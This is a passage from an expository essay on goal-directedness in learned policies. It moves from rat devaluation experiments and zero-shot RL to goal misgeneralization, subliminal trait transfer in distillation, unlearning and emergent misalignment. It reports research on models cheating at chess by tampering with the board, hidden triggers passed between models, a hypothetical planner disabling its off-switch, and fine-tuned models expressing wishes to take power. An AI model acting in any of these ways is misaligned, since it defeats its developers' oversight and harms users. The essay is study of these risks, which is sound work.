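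If the sceptics are right, the safety argument covers only the first stage of training, because after that the original data no longer determine what the policy does. Suppose a delivery firm trains a driving policy on data from considerate drivers and then rewards it for short delivery times. The later training will tend to remove any courtesy that slows deliveries, unless the firm also rewards courtesy or limits how far the policy can change.

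*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies drift under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's final answer. It measures drift as the KL divergence from human language to the trained model. An optimal model always reaches the correct answer, so it gives zero probability to any response that ends in a wrong one. Human language gives every response a nonzero probability, so the optimal model's drift is infinite.

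Infinite drift by this measure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that wrote exactly as people do when they are right, and never made a mistake, would also have it. If people are right half the time, that model's divergence in the other direction, which KL penalties normally use, would be only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

More troublingly, the proof allows the optimal model to write any reasoning, however unlike a human's, as long as the final answer is correct. A penalty for moving away from the original model can keep the reasoning more human-like, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own proposal, which they expect to allow performance somewhat above human level but perhaps not the best a machine could achieve.

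## Whether an amortized policy can pursue a new goal

Further training can change what a policy aims at, but Millidge's side of the debate claims that a policy can't take on new goals once its training is over. *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a forum post summarizing Millidge's essay, argues that unless the network has learned to search, such a policy has no objective to replace, because the fixed function it evaluates doesn't minimize any particular objective.

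Whether an amortized policy can pursue a new goal depends on where its goal is located. Training may have fixed the goal in the network's parameters, or the goal may be an input that a user can change at any time. A policy may also have learned a goal that its developers did not intend and may not notice.

### Habits and the devaluation test

Psychologists faced a similar problem when studying animals. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because it has formed a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. The rat behaves the same way in both cases, as long as the food is worth having. Psychologists distinguish the two cases with the outcome-devaluation test, which makes the food worthless.

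In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then put the rats off the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. When they returned the rats to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. A rat pressing purely out of habit should press as before, because nothing has happened to weaken the habit. These rats pressed less, so their pressing must have depended on what they expected to get.

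Longer training can remove this effect. In a later experiment by Adams, devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned food with 100 presses but not in rats that had earned it with 500. Colwill and Rescorla, however, reported conflicting results.

The experimenters withhold the pellets during the test so that the rats can't react to tasting them. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two cues, and some of them then learned to dislike the pellets. Without pellets, these rats pressed the correct lever as often as the others did. Once presses produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others. If the researchers had run only the second test, they might have mistaken a reaction to food the rats disliked for a choice based on the food they expected.

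The same difference can appear in a learning program. Suppose a left lever gives a pellet worth 10 and a right lever gives a drink worth 6. A planner stores what each lever produces and what each product is worth. A habit learner stores only a 10 for pressing left and a 6 for pressing right. If the pellet's value falls to 0, the planner switches to the right lever at once. The habit learner keeps pressing left until its stored number for that lever falls below 6, which takes five presses if each worthless pellet reduces the number by a tenth.

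### The two-step task

Devaluation is normally a one-off test. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which values keep changing, in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. Seventeen people made two choices on each of 201 trials. They first chose between two symbols, each of which led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen otherwise. On the screen they reached, they chose between two more options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

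Trials in which a player lands on the less likely screen and wins help distinguish habit learners from planners. Suppose symbol A leads to green 70% of the time, symbol B leads to yellow 70% of the time, and a player picks A, lands on yellow and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because a win followed it. A planner becomes more likely to pick B, because B is more likely to lead back to yellow. If the win raises the planner's estimate of yellow's value by 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.03 and the value of B by 0.07.

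People used both strategies. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two, and the median weights were 61 per cent for habit-like learning and 39 per cent for planning. In brain scans, a signal in the ventral striatum that researchers had associated with habit-like learning also reflected planning, and did so more in people whose choices relied more on planning.

A system can fail this test and still be able to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning earns people little extra money in the original version of the task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of planning in that task among brain-damaged patients or healthy controls, but the researchers could measure how far ahead people searched in a different game, Four-in-a-Row.

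Passing the test isn't conclusive for a network either. Engineers could train a policy on thousands of versions of the two-step task and include its recent choices and wins in the input. The policy might then learn to switch symbols after an unusual win simply as the right response to that pattern. The test is informative only if the training included no similar changes of value.

### Giving the test to a network

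The rats learned during the experiment that the pellets made them ill. A network with frozen parameters can't learn this, and if reward isn't among its inputs, it will behave the same way whatever the reward becomes, so it would fail the test trivially. A fair test has to give the network some experience of the new value without letting it practise the behaviour being tested.

For example, engineers could train an agent in a maze with a blue object worth 10 points in one wing and a red object worth 6 in the other. They would then train it briefly in short episodes that start beside the objects, where touching blue now loses points. Then they would freeze the network, put the agent at the entrance, where it can see neither object, and record which way it turns. If it still heads for the blue wing, the route is a habit. The extra training changes parameters that the whole network shares, so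 it might disrupt the agent's behaviour in general. As a control, the engineers should devalue red instead in some copies of the agent. For a behaviourally cloned policy, which never receives rewards, they could add demonstrations of the planner avoiding blue at close range.

The result would matter for safety, because a policy that can't adopt a new goal may also be unable to drop an old behaviour. Suppose a planner disables its off-switch because shutdown would prevent it from earning a reward. If engineers remove the reward, the planner no longer has a reason to touch the switch. A policy that has copied the behaviour as a habit will keep disabling the switch until someone retrains the policy.

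### Goals as inputs

Engineers can avoid this rigidity by making the goal an input. The value function Q(x, u) predicts total reward for only one goal. A universal value function Q(x, u, g) does so for every goal g in some set, such as all the places a robot might have to reach. In Amos's terms, the context is now the pair (x, g), and the context distribution covers goals as well as states. A policy that has practised reaching a thousand places in a building can probably reach one it never practised. That goal is new in a modest sense, since it comes from the training distribution.

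Successor features allow larger changes. Engineers choose a list of features φ(x) that describe each state, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(x). For each policy π, a network learns the features that the policy can expect to meet:

ψ_π(x, u) = E[φ(x₁) + γφ(x₂) + γ²φ(x₃) + …]

Here x₁, x₂, … are the states that follow action u, and γ is the discount rate. The policy's value is w · ψ_π(x, u). The weights w express the goal and are not part of the prediction, so a user can change them without relearning the prediction.

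Suppose a tidying robot has learned two policies. On average, the first collects three cups and no papers, and the second collects one cup and two papers. Their feature counts are (3, 0) and (1, 2).

| Goal | Weights | First policy | Second policy | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect cups | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | first |
| Collect papers | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | second |
| Cups, with papers worth half | (1, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | first |
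| Leave cups alone | (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 | second |

The robot needs only a little multiplication and one comparison to respond to a new goal. It doesn't search through future states. The last row shows the price of this, since the robot still picks up a cup when told to leave cups alone. A planner would have found the obvious solution of staying where it is. (The robot can repeat the comparison before every action and switch between its policies, which sometimes works better than either policy alone, but it still depends on the stored predictions.)

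Such a robot is a direct optimizer over a short list of policies, and all its information about their consequences comes from amortization. It also passes the devaluation test, because it switches to papers as soon as cups lose their value, as a planner would.

Blocking a route would distinguish the robot from a planner. If someone locks the room that contains the papers, the second policy will collect (1, 0), but the stored prediction remains (1, 2). A robot with the goal (0, 1) still chooses the second policy and goes to the locked door, whereas a planner with a corrected map would not. A test for planning in a network should therefore change a route as well as a value.

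### One policy for a whole family of rewards

Successor features limit the user to goals that the chosen features can express. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts successor features with forward-backward representations, which learn their own features and can in theory represent any reward function.

The method starts from the successor measure M(x, u, x′). This is how often a policy will visit state x′ after taking action u in state x, with later visits discounted. Anyone who knew M could find the policy's value for any reward function by multiplying the reward of each state by M and adding up the results. In a large environment, M has far too many entries to store, so the method approximates it with two short vectors:

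M(x, u, x′) ≈ F(x, u, z) · B(x′) ρ(x′)

The forward vector F summarizes where the policy goes from the current state, and the backward vector B summarizes the state it reaches. ρ(x′) is how often x′ appears in the training experience, and the vector z identifies one policy in a continuous family.

To request a new goal, the user supplies the rewards of some sample states. The program computes

z = average of r(x′) B(x′)

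over those states, and the policy for this z then chooses the action with the highest F(x, u, z) · z, which estimates the total reward. For a robot with continuous movements, a policy network learns this last maximization as well, so acting takes a single evaluation. To have the robot reach a particular state, the user sets z to that state's B.

Nobody has to specify a reward during training. The program draws many vectors z and improves the policy for each, so it amortizes over a family of reward functions. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning as optimal behaviour on any reward function supplied at test time, without more training or planning. If this worked perfectly, a learned map could pursue new goals as well as a planner does.

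### Results with a simulated human body

Meta Motivo, a policy from Meta, is one of the most ambitious attempts so far. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used forward-backward representations to train it to control a simulated human body and to move like the people in about 29 hours of motion recordings. They then tested it on 45 reward functions and 50 poses without training it on those tasks.

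For comparison, they trained a separate policy from scratch for each task with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also ran a planner that used the simulator's true dynamics.

| Method | Work needed for a new task | Average reward | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | training from scratch | 249.7 | 98% |
| Planner | search while acting | 178.5 | 73% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | computing z | 151.7 | 48% |
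| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | computing z | 179.9 | 66% |

The smaller version of Meta Motivo achieved 61 per cent of TD3's reward on average, and the larger one 72 per cent. The planner took at least 30 minutes to produce 300 steps, which is ten seconds of movement. The smaller Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, mostly to compute z. The larger version matched the planner's average reward, so searching at the time of action isn't necessary for pursuing new goals of this kind. The planner was not very strong, though, since TD3 beat it easily.

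Fifty people also watched clips of Meta Motivo and the TD3 policies. They judged the two about equally successful on the reward tasks, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 in 4 per cent. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that the reward functions leave much of the behaviour open. For example, a reward for jumping might not specify what the arms should do. TD3 then does whatever scores best, while Meta Motivo moves more as a person might.

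This is more likely due to the human recordings than to amortization preventing extreme choices, because the TD3 policies are amortized too. TD3 trains a policy network on an estimated value. The recordings bias the policy towards ordinary movement whatever the goal, which may account for part of the lost reward.

Meta Motivo does badly on tasks far from the recordings, such as movements on the ground, and its falls and attempts to stand up sometimes look unnatural. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects. *OMG* (2026) groups it with BFM-Zero, a similar policy for humanoid robots, and observes that such policies have mostly learned skills close to the level of basic movement. *OMG* adds a separate system that translates language, sound or human motion into movements for the robot to follow.

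### What "novel" still excludes

"Any reward function" means any function of the states that the policy can tell apart. Suppose a robot's training gave the same vector B to a cup in the middle of a table and a cup at its edge, and both were equally common. Rewarding the first situation then produces the same z as rewarding the second by the same amount, so the robot will do the same thing whichever one the user asked for.

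Some objectives aren't sums of rewards over states. For example, a guard robot might have to spread its visits evenly over several rooms, so the value of visiting one room depends on all the other visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method is generally suboptimal for such objectives. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, while the standard policies always take the action with the highest estimated value.

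The policy also needs enough experience to learn from. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that when the training data cover too little of the environment, forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that training on a fixed dataset can cause errors in the estimated value of actions missing from it.

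It is also a problem if the world starts to work differently, as with the tidying robot and the locked door, because the vectors F describe where actions led during training and changing z doesn't update them.

| Change after training | Policy with a fixed goal | Policy with the goal as an input | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome loses its value | carries on | changes as soon as it gets the new goal | changes as soon as it gets the new goal |
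| Someone blocks the usual route | carries on, unless it trained on blocked routes | carries on, unless it trained on blocked routes | finds another route once its model is correct |
| The new goal involves something never learned | carries on | can't represent the goal | can pursue it only if its model predicts that thing |

A planner that models only the body couldn't plan to open a door either. But engineers can correct or extend its model without changing the rest of the planner, whereas a learned policy would need more training.

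Within these limits, a policy that takes the goal as an input inherits the planner's ability to pursue new goals, and whoever supplies the goal, rather than whoever runs the training, decides what it pursues. Its developers also can't give much assurance that they never trained it on harmful goals, because when a program draws z at random, the policy trains on many goals that nobody has examined, and some of them may be harmful.

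### Goals acquired by accident

A policy sometimes behaves as if it had a goal that its developers never chose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization when the policy still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. The term doesn't cover policies that fail to do anything sensible.

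Their best-known example is the CoinRun agent, which usually ran past the coin when the coin was no longer beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. The agent also avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide its failure to pursue it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, presumably because the coin was often in its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

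A little variety in where the coin appears during training largely fixes the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent then went for coins wherever they were, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

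*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy with an average loss of at most ε, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the substitute. The same arithmetic limited what we could conclude about copies of planners in rare situations.

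In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, the cheese was usually in a dish, and the mouse could learn to seek the dish instead. Putting the cheese outside the dish in 1 per cent of the training mazes was enough to prevent this.

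Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that select the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese does very badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select more such mazes. The strongest version worked in every environment, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible result exactly. In one environment, a version that estimated this result did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, and the researchers acknowledge that in practice it may not be.

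### How coherent the accidental goals are

Brown and Young (2026) studied accidental goals more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to fetch an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

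Nothing in the training told the agents how to choose between two objects. To see whether their choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. The scores then correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. If the agent had behaved erratically with unfamiliar pairs, the accuracy would have been near 50 per cent.

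Agents also continued to favour features of their first object after the second round of training, even when the second object didn't share them. If a feature appeared in both rounds, agents came to prefer it more strongly and developed weaker preferences for new features, so swapping the order of the rounds could change their final preferences considerably. Developers who give a policy a new goal by further training may therefore get one that pursues a mixture of the old and new goals.

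It is hard to guess which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. An agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line relied more on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young's method for predicting such choices simulates how a few underlying preferences change during training. It predicted their agents' choices well, including for types of training it hadn't been fitted to, although only in simple mazes.

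The developers didn't expect these accidental goals, but training had already rewarded behavior that fit them. The CoinRun agent, for example, earned its reward in every training level by running right. None of these experiments shows a policy adopting an unrelated goal after training ends. The claim that a learned map can't aim at goals it was never trained on therefore still holds in a weak form, but "trained on" has to include everything that happened to go along with reward. In a complex environment, that could include many things nobody has listed.

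### Goal or habit

An agent can have consistent preferences without representing a goal. A simple tendency to approach whatever most resembles the training object would also produce consistent scores.

The evidence from CoinRun suggests that the agent acts from something like a habit. One part of its network chooses actions, and another, called the critic, estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and that across 950 images a coin made no discernible difference to them. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that chose actions to reach the states its critic rated highest would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right.

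Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. Agents that monitored their own internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after making mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the network's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent can't have compared the coin with the end of the level and preferred the end.

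The mouse that heads for the corner is a harder case. It faces a different maze every time, so one memorized sequence of moves wouldn't work. Langosco and colleagues applied a statistical test, adapted from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, to paths through a small grid. They compared how probable each path would be for an agent seeking some square with how probable it would be under a fixed rule with no goal. The test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a policy that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and a 7 per cent probability for one that had memorized a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

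This test can distinguish an aimless policy from one that reliably reaches some place, but it can't show how the policy gets there, because a table of stored moves would get the same result as a planner. Langosco and colleagues also say the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

Engineers could extend the devaluation test by training a mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner and also teaching it to fetch a second reward elsewhere in the maze. They would then give it a few short episodes that start beside the corner, where reaching the corner now loses it points. After freezing the network, they would start the mouse far from the corner in mazes it has never seen, with both rewards removed. A mouse that still heads for the corner is following a habit, however skilfully it navigates. If it goes to the second reward's usual place instead, its behaviour depends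 on what it expects to find. To check whether the extra training merely made the mice avoid wherever it took place, the engineers would devalue the second place for another group.

An agent with successor features can pass that test without planning, so a second stage would change the routes. The engineers would close a passage without changing how it looks, and let the mouse discover this in episodes that start next to it. When the mouse then starts far away, it should avoid the passage if it plans, but walk up to it before turning back if it relies on stored predictions. The Sokoban networks replaced blocked paths in their internal plans, so some model-free agents might pass this stage too, at least when they can see the obstacle.

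The answer would affect how developers should correct such a policy. If the mouse goes to the corner because of what it expects to find there, a few bad experiences in the corner should change its behaviour throughout the maze. If it has only a habit, the same experiences will teach it to avoid the last few squares, but it will keep setting off toward the corner until the developers retrain it on the rest of the route.

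## What language models inherit from the outputs they are trained on

Many language models learn from text that another language model wrote, because developers distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The bounds on copying suggest that a good student will behave like its teacher on questions like those in its training data, but they don't cover its behavior on other questions. Experiments have found that a student can take on a trait that appears nowhere in its training text, and can fail to take on an ability that its teacher had but didn't show.

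### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that one language model can pass traits to another through text unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else. The student is the same model without the instruction. After training on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, it names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the teacher and student were fine-tuned from different base models.

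Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a tendency to cheat can pass between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. In their chess environment, a language model plays an engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. An evolutionary search found a steering vector (a set of numbers added to the model's activations) that scored highly on a reward for winning and for cheating. With this vector, the model tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6 per cent of its games. The researchers then trained three copies of the original model on 100,000 number sequences generated by the cheating model.

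These students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games and won 43.2 per cent. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9 per cent of games. Students trained on numbers from the original model, or from models with random steering vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent, so training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating.

This experiment concerns a copy of an optimized policy. A search had already chosen the steering vector for its reward before the teacher wrote any numbers. But at each position, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the one token it wrote. Each student also played only 64 games, and Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how much this matters in commercial distillation.

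In another of their experiments, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and otherwise in English. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none of the others. A tester who used only men's names would have missed this behaviour. When the researchers trained a student on the numbers without the probabilities, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0 per cent.

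Even a new skill can partly pass from teacher to student in this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, which no text could have described. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after filtering out all digits. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

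*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how much training on a teacher's outputs changes the student's other traits as well as the teacher's own, and finds that a related trait sometimes increases more. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald might increase its student's preference for another colour more than its preference for emerald.

### Why the starting weights matter

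Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trace the condition of a shared base model to a mathematical argument by Cloud and colleagues. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + Δ those of the teacher, where Δ is small. On a prompt x, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. Now let a student start at θ₀ and take one training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. It moves by

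η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η sets the size of the step and the sum runs over the training prompts. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, take the inner product with Δ:

η Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it about the same, even though nobody trained the student on that loss. In principle, that loss could be a dangerous objective.

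Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training a teacher to like cats raises a to 1, which also changes its answer about numbers to 1. A student that learns to give this answer moves both parameters equally, to 0.5 each, so its liking for cats rises to half the teacher's. But if the student's liking for cats were a − b, the same training would leave it at 0. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that, for a bias to pass from teacher to student, the two models must share the structures that connect the bias to changes in unrelated outputs.

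The argument covers small changes and a single step. It doesn't establish how large the effect will be or rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

### Abilities that stay behind

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Existing "unlearning" methods can stop a model from showing the ability, but a little further training usually brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a student of such a model would still have the ability. (Cloud is also an author of that paper, as is Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems.)

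Researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two models' outputs were nearly identical, and trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle too. When they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model picked it up quickly, whereas the randomly initialized network took about as long as the oracle, which had never learned Korean. Models that had learned multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

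In practice developers have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with teachers that had been through ordinary unlearning. The fresh students again relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, though the benefit was smaller when the unlearning had worked badly. The researchers also tried starting the student from the teacher's weights mixed with random noise, rather than from scratch. More noise made relearning slower but took more computing to repair. On a 2-billion-parameter model with knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, this method slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge scores by 4.88 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off.

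A toy model shows how two networks can behave alike and relearn at different speeds. Let c be a model's knowledge of Korean and g a gate that controls whether it uses that knowledge, so that its performance in Korean is gc. Suppose unlearning sets g to 0 and leaves c at 1. A fresh student might have g and c both at 0.01, which gives almost the same performance. If both models are then trained to minimize (1 − gc)², the slope with respect to g has a magnitude of 2 in the unlearned model and about 0.02 in the student, so g initially rises about a hundred times faster in the unlearned model.

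The starting weights can explain the results of both subliminal learning and the unlearning experiments. In subliminal learning, the weights that the student and teacher share connect the numbers to a preference for cats. In the unlearning experiments, the old weights still contain the Korean ability that the model seemed to have forgotten. A freshly initialized network has neither the connection nor the ability, and the teacher's outputs don't contain enough information to rebuild them.

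The two kinds of experiment also differ in that the cat-loving teacher would have named cats if asked, while the unlearned model showed little ability even when tested directly. Lee and colleagues studied abilities that take a lot of training to acquire, and a disposition may need much less. Their result therefore doesn't establish that a fresh student would not acquire a teacher's tendency to seek power.

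A student that starts from random weights can still acquire a dangerous ability that its teacher's behaviour requires. Leela's network learned to look ahead by training on the results of a search, presumably because it couldn't predict them well otherwise. A student is likely to lack one of its teacher's abilities only if it can reproduce the training outputs without that ability.

### How far transfer reaches between different models

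Tang and colleagues directly tested the condition that teacher and student share starting weights. They used versions of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter language model, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. Students trained on number sequences written by teachers with a favourite animal, while control students trained on sequences from teachers without a preference. The middle column of the table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control did, and the last column gives the median increase, among those students, in the probability of naming it.

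| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights therefore aren't necessary, but without them the effect is usually tiny. The largest effects between different models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. Animal preferences in such a small model may also be a poor guide to dangerous traits in large ones.

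Cloud and colleagues' condition held better in the letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. A Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated requests. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5 per cent after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on an ordinary Qwen model's. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9 per cent.

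Distillation often gives the student more than sampled text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. When Tang and colleagues used this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is less mysterious than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names greatly reduced the transfer, and eliminated almost all of it in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes.

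Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is too fragile to transfer traits dependably. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in training and 12.9 per cent without it. The original rate was 8.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

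The strongest evidence of transfer between different models comes from ordinary answers rather than numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, with opposite endings for the two versions. One version learned to accept risks to people to get a job done, and the other learned to avoid them. They tested both on ManagerBench, where an agent must choose between its assigned objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-accepting version avoided harm in 24.9 per cent of cases, and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3 per cent.

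Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that both could solve. They trained smaller models with different base models on these answers. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one, with rates of 58.7 versus 31.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 51.5 versus 28.1 per cent for Granite-4.1-8B. The gap between the teachers was 31 percentage points, so the students reproduced most of it even though they were trained only on correct answers to exam-style questions.

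Much of the signal was in the about 2 per cent of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had little effect. Further training on preferred answers made the students more careful but didn't remove the difference between them.

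The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and one of its students showed almost no effect. The teacher's disposition also did not consistently change how often students refused harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could miss it. These teachers learned from written examples rather than from an optimizer, but they passed on a readiness to pursue an objective despite a risk to people, which is close to what people fear in optimizers.

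### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

A model can also go well beyond the bad examples in its training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then expressed a wish to harm people and take power, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that in the original study the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing the results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

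Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared training on insecure code with training on secure code as a control, since any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, but when trained on insecure code it had the speaker threaten the betrayer with a gun. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

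In this study, larger models were more susceptible, and the two with a consistent effect had 235 and 671 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models on thirteen datasets and finds no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The models it tests also became less coherent, and some became less capable, which can look like a change in values on a crude test.

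The rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised this rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the changes that different datasets cause inside a model. It reports that removing the pattern associated with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, so these datasets may not all produce misalignment through the same internal change.

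Developers may be able to avoid or reduce misalignment by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate. In five of the seven runs where open models became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier point at which the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate reduced misalignment by about three quarters and retained nearly all of the task performance. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong case of better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

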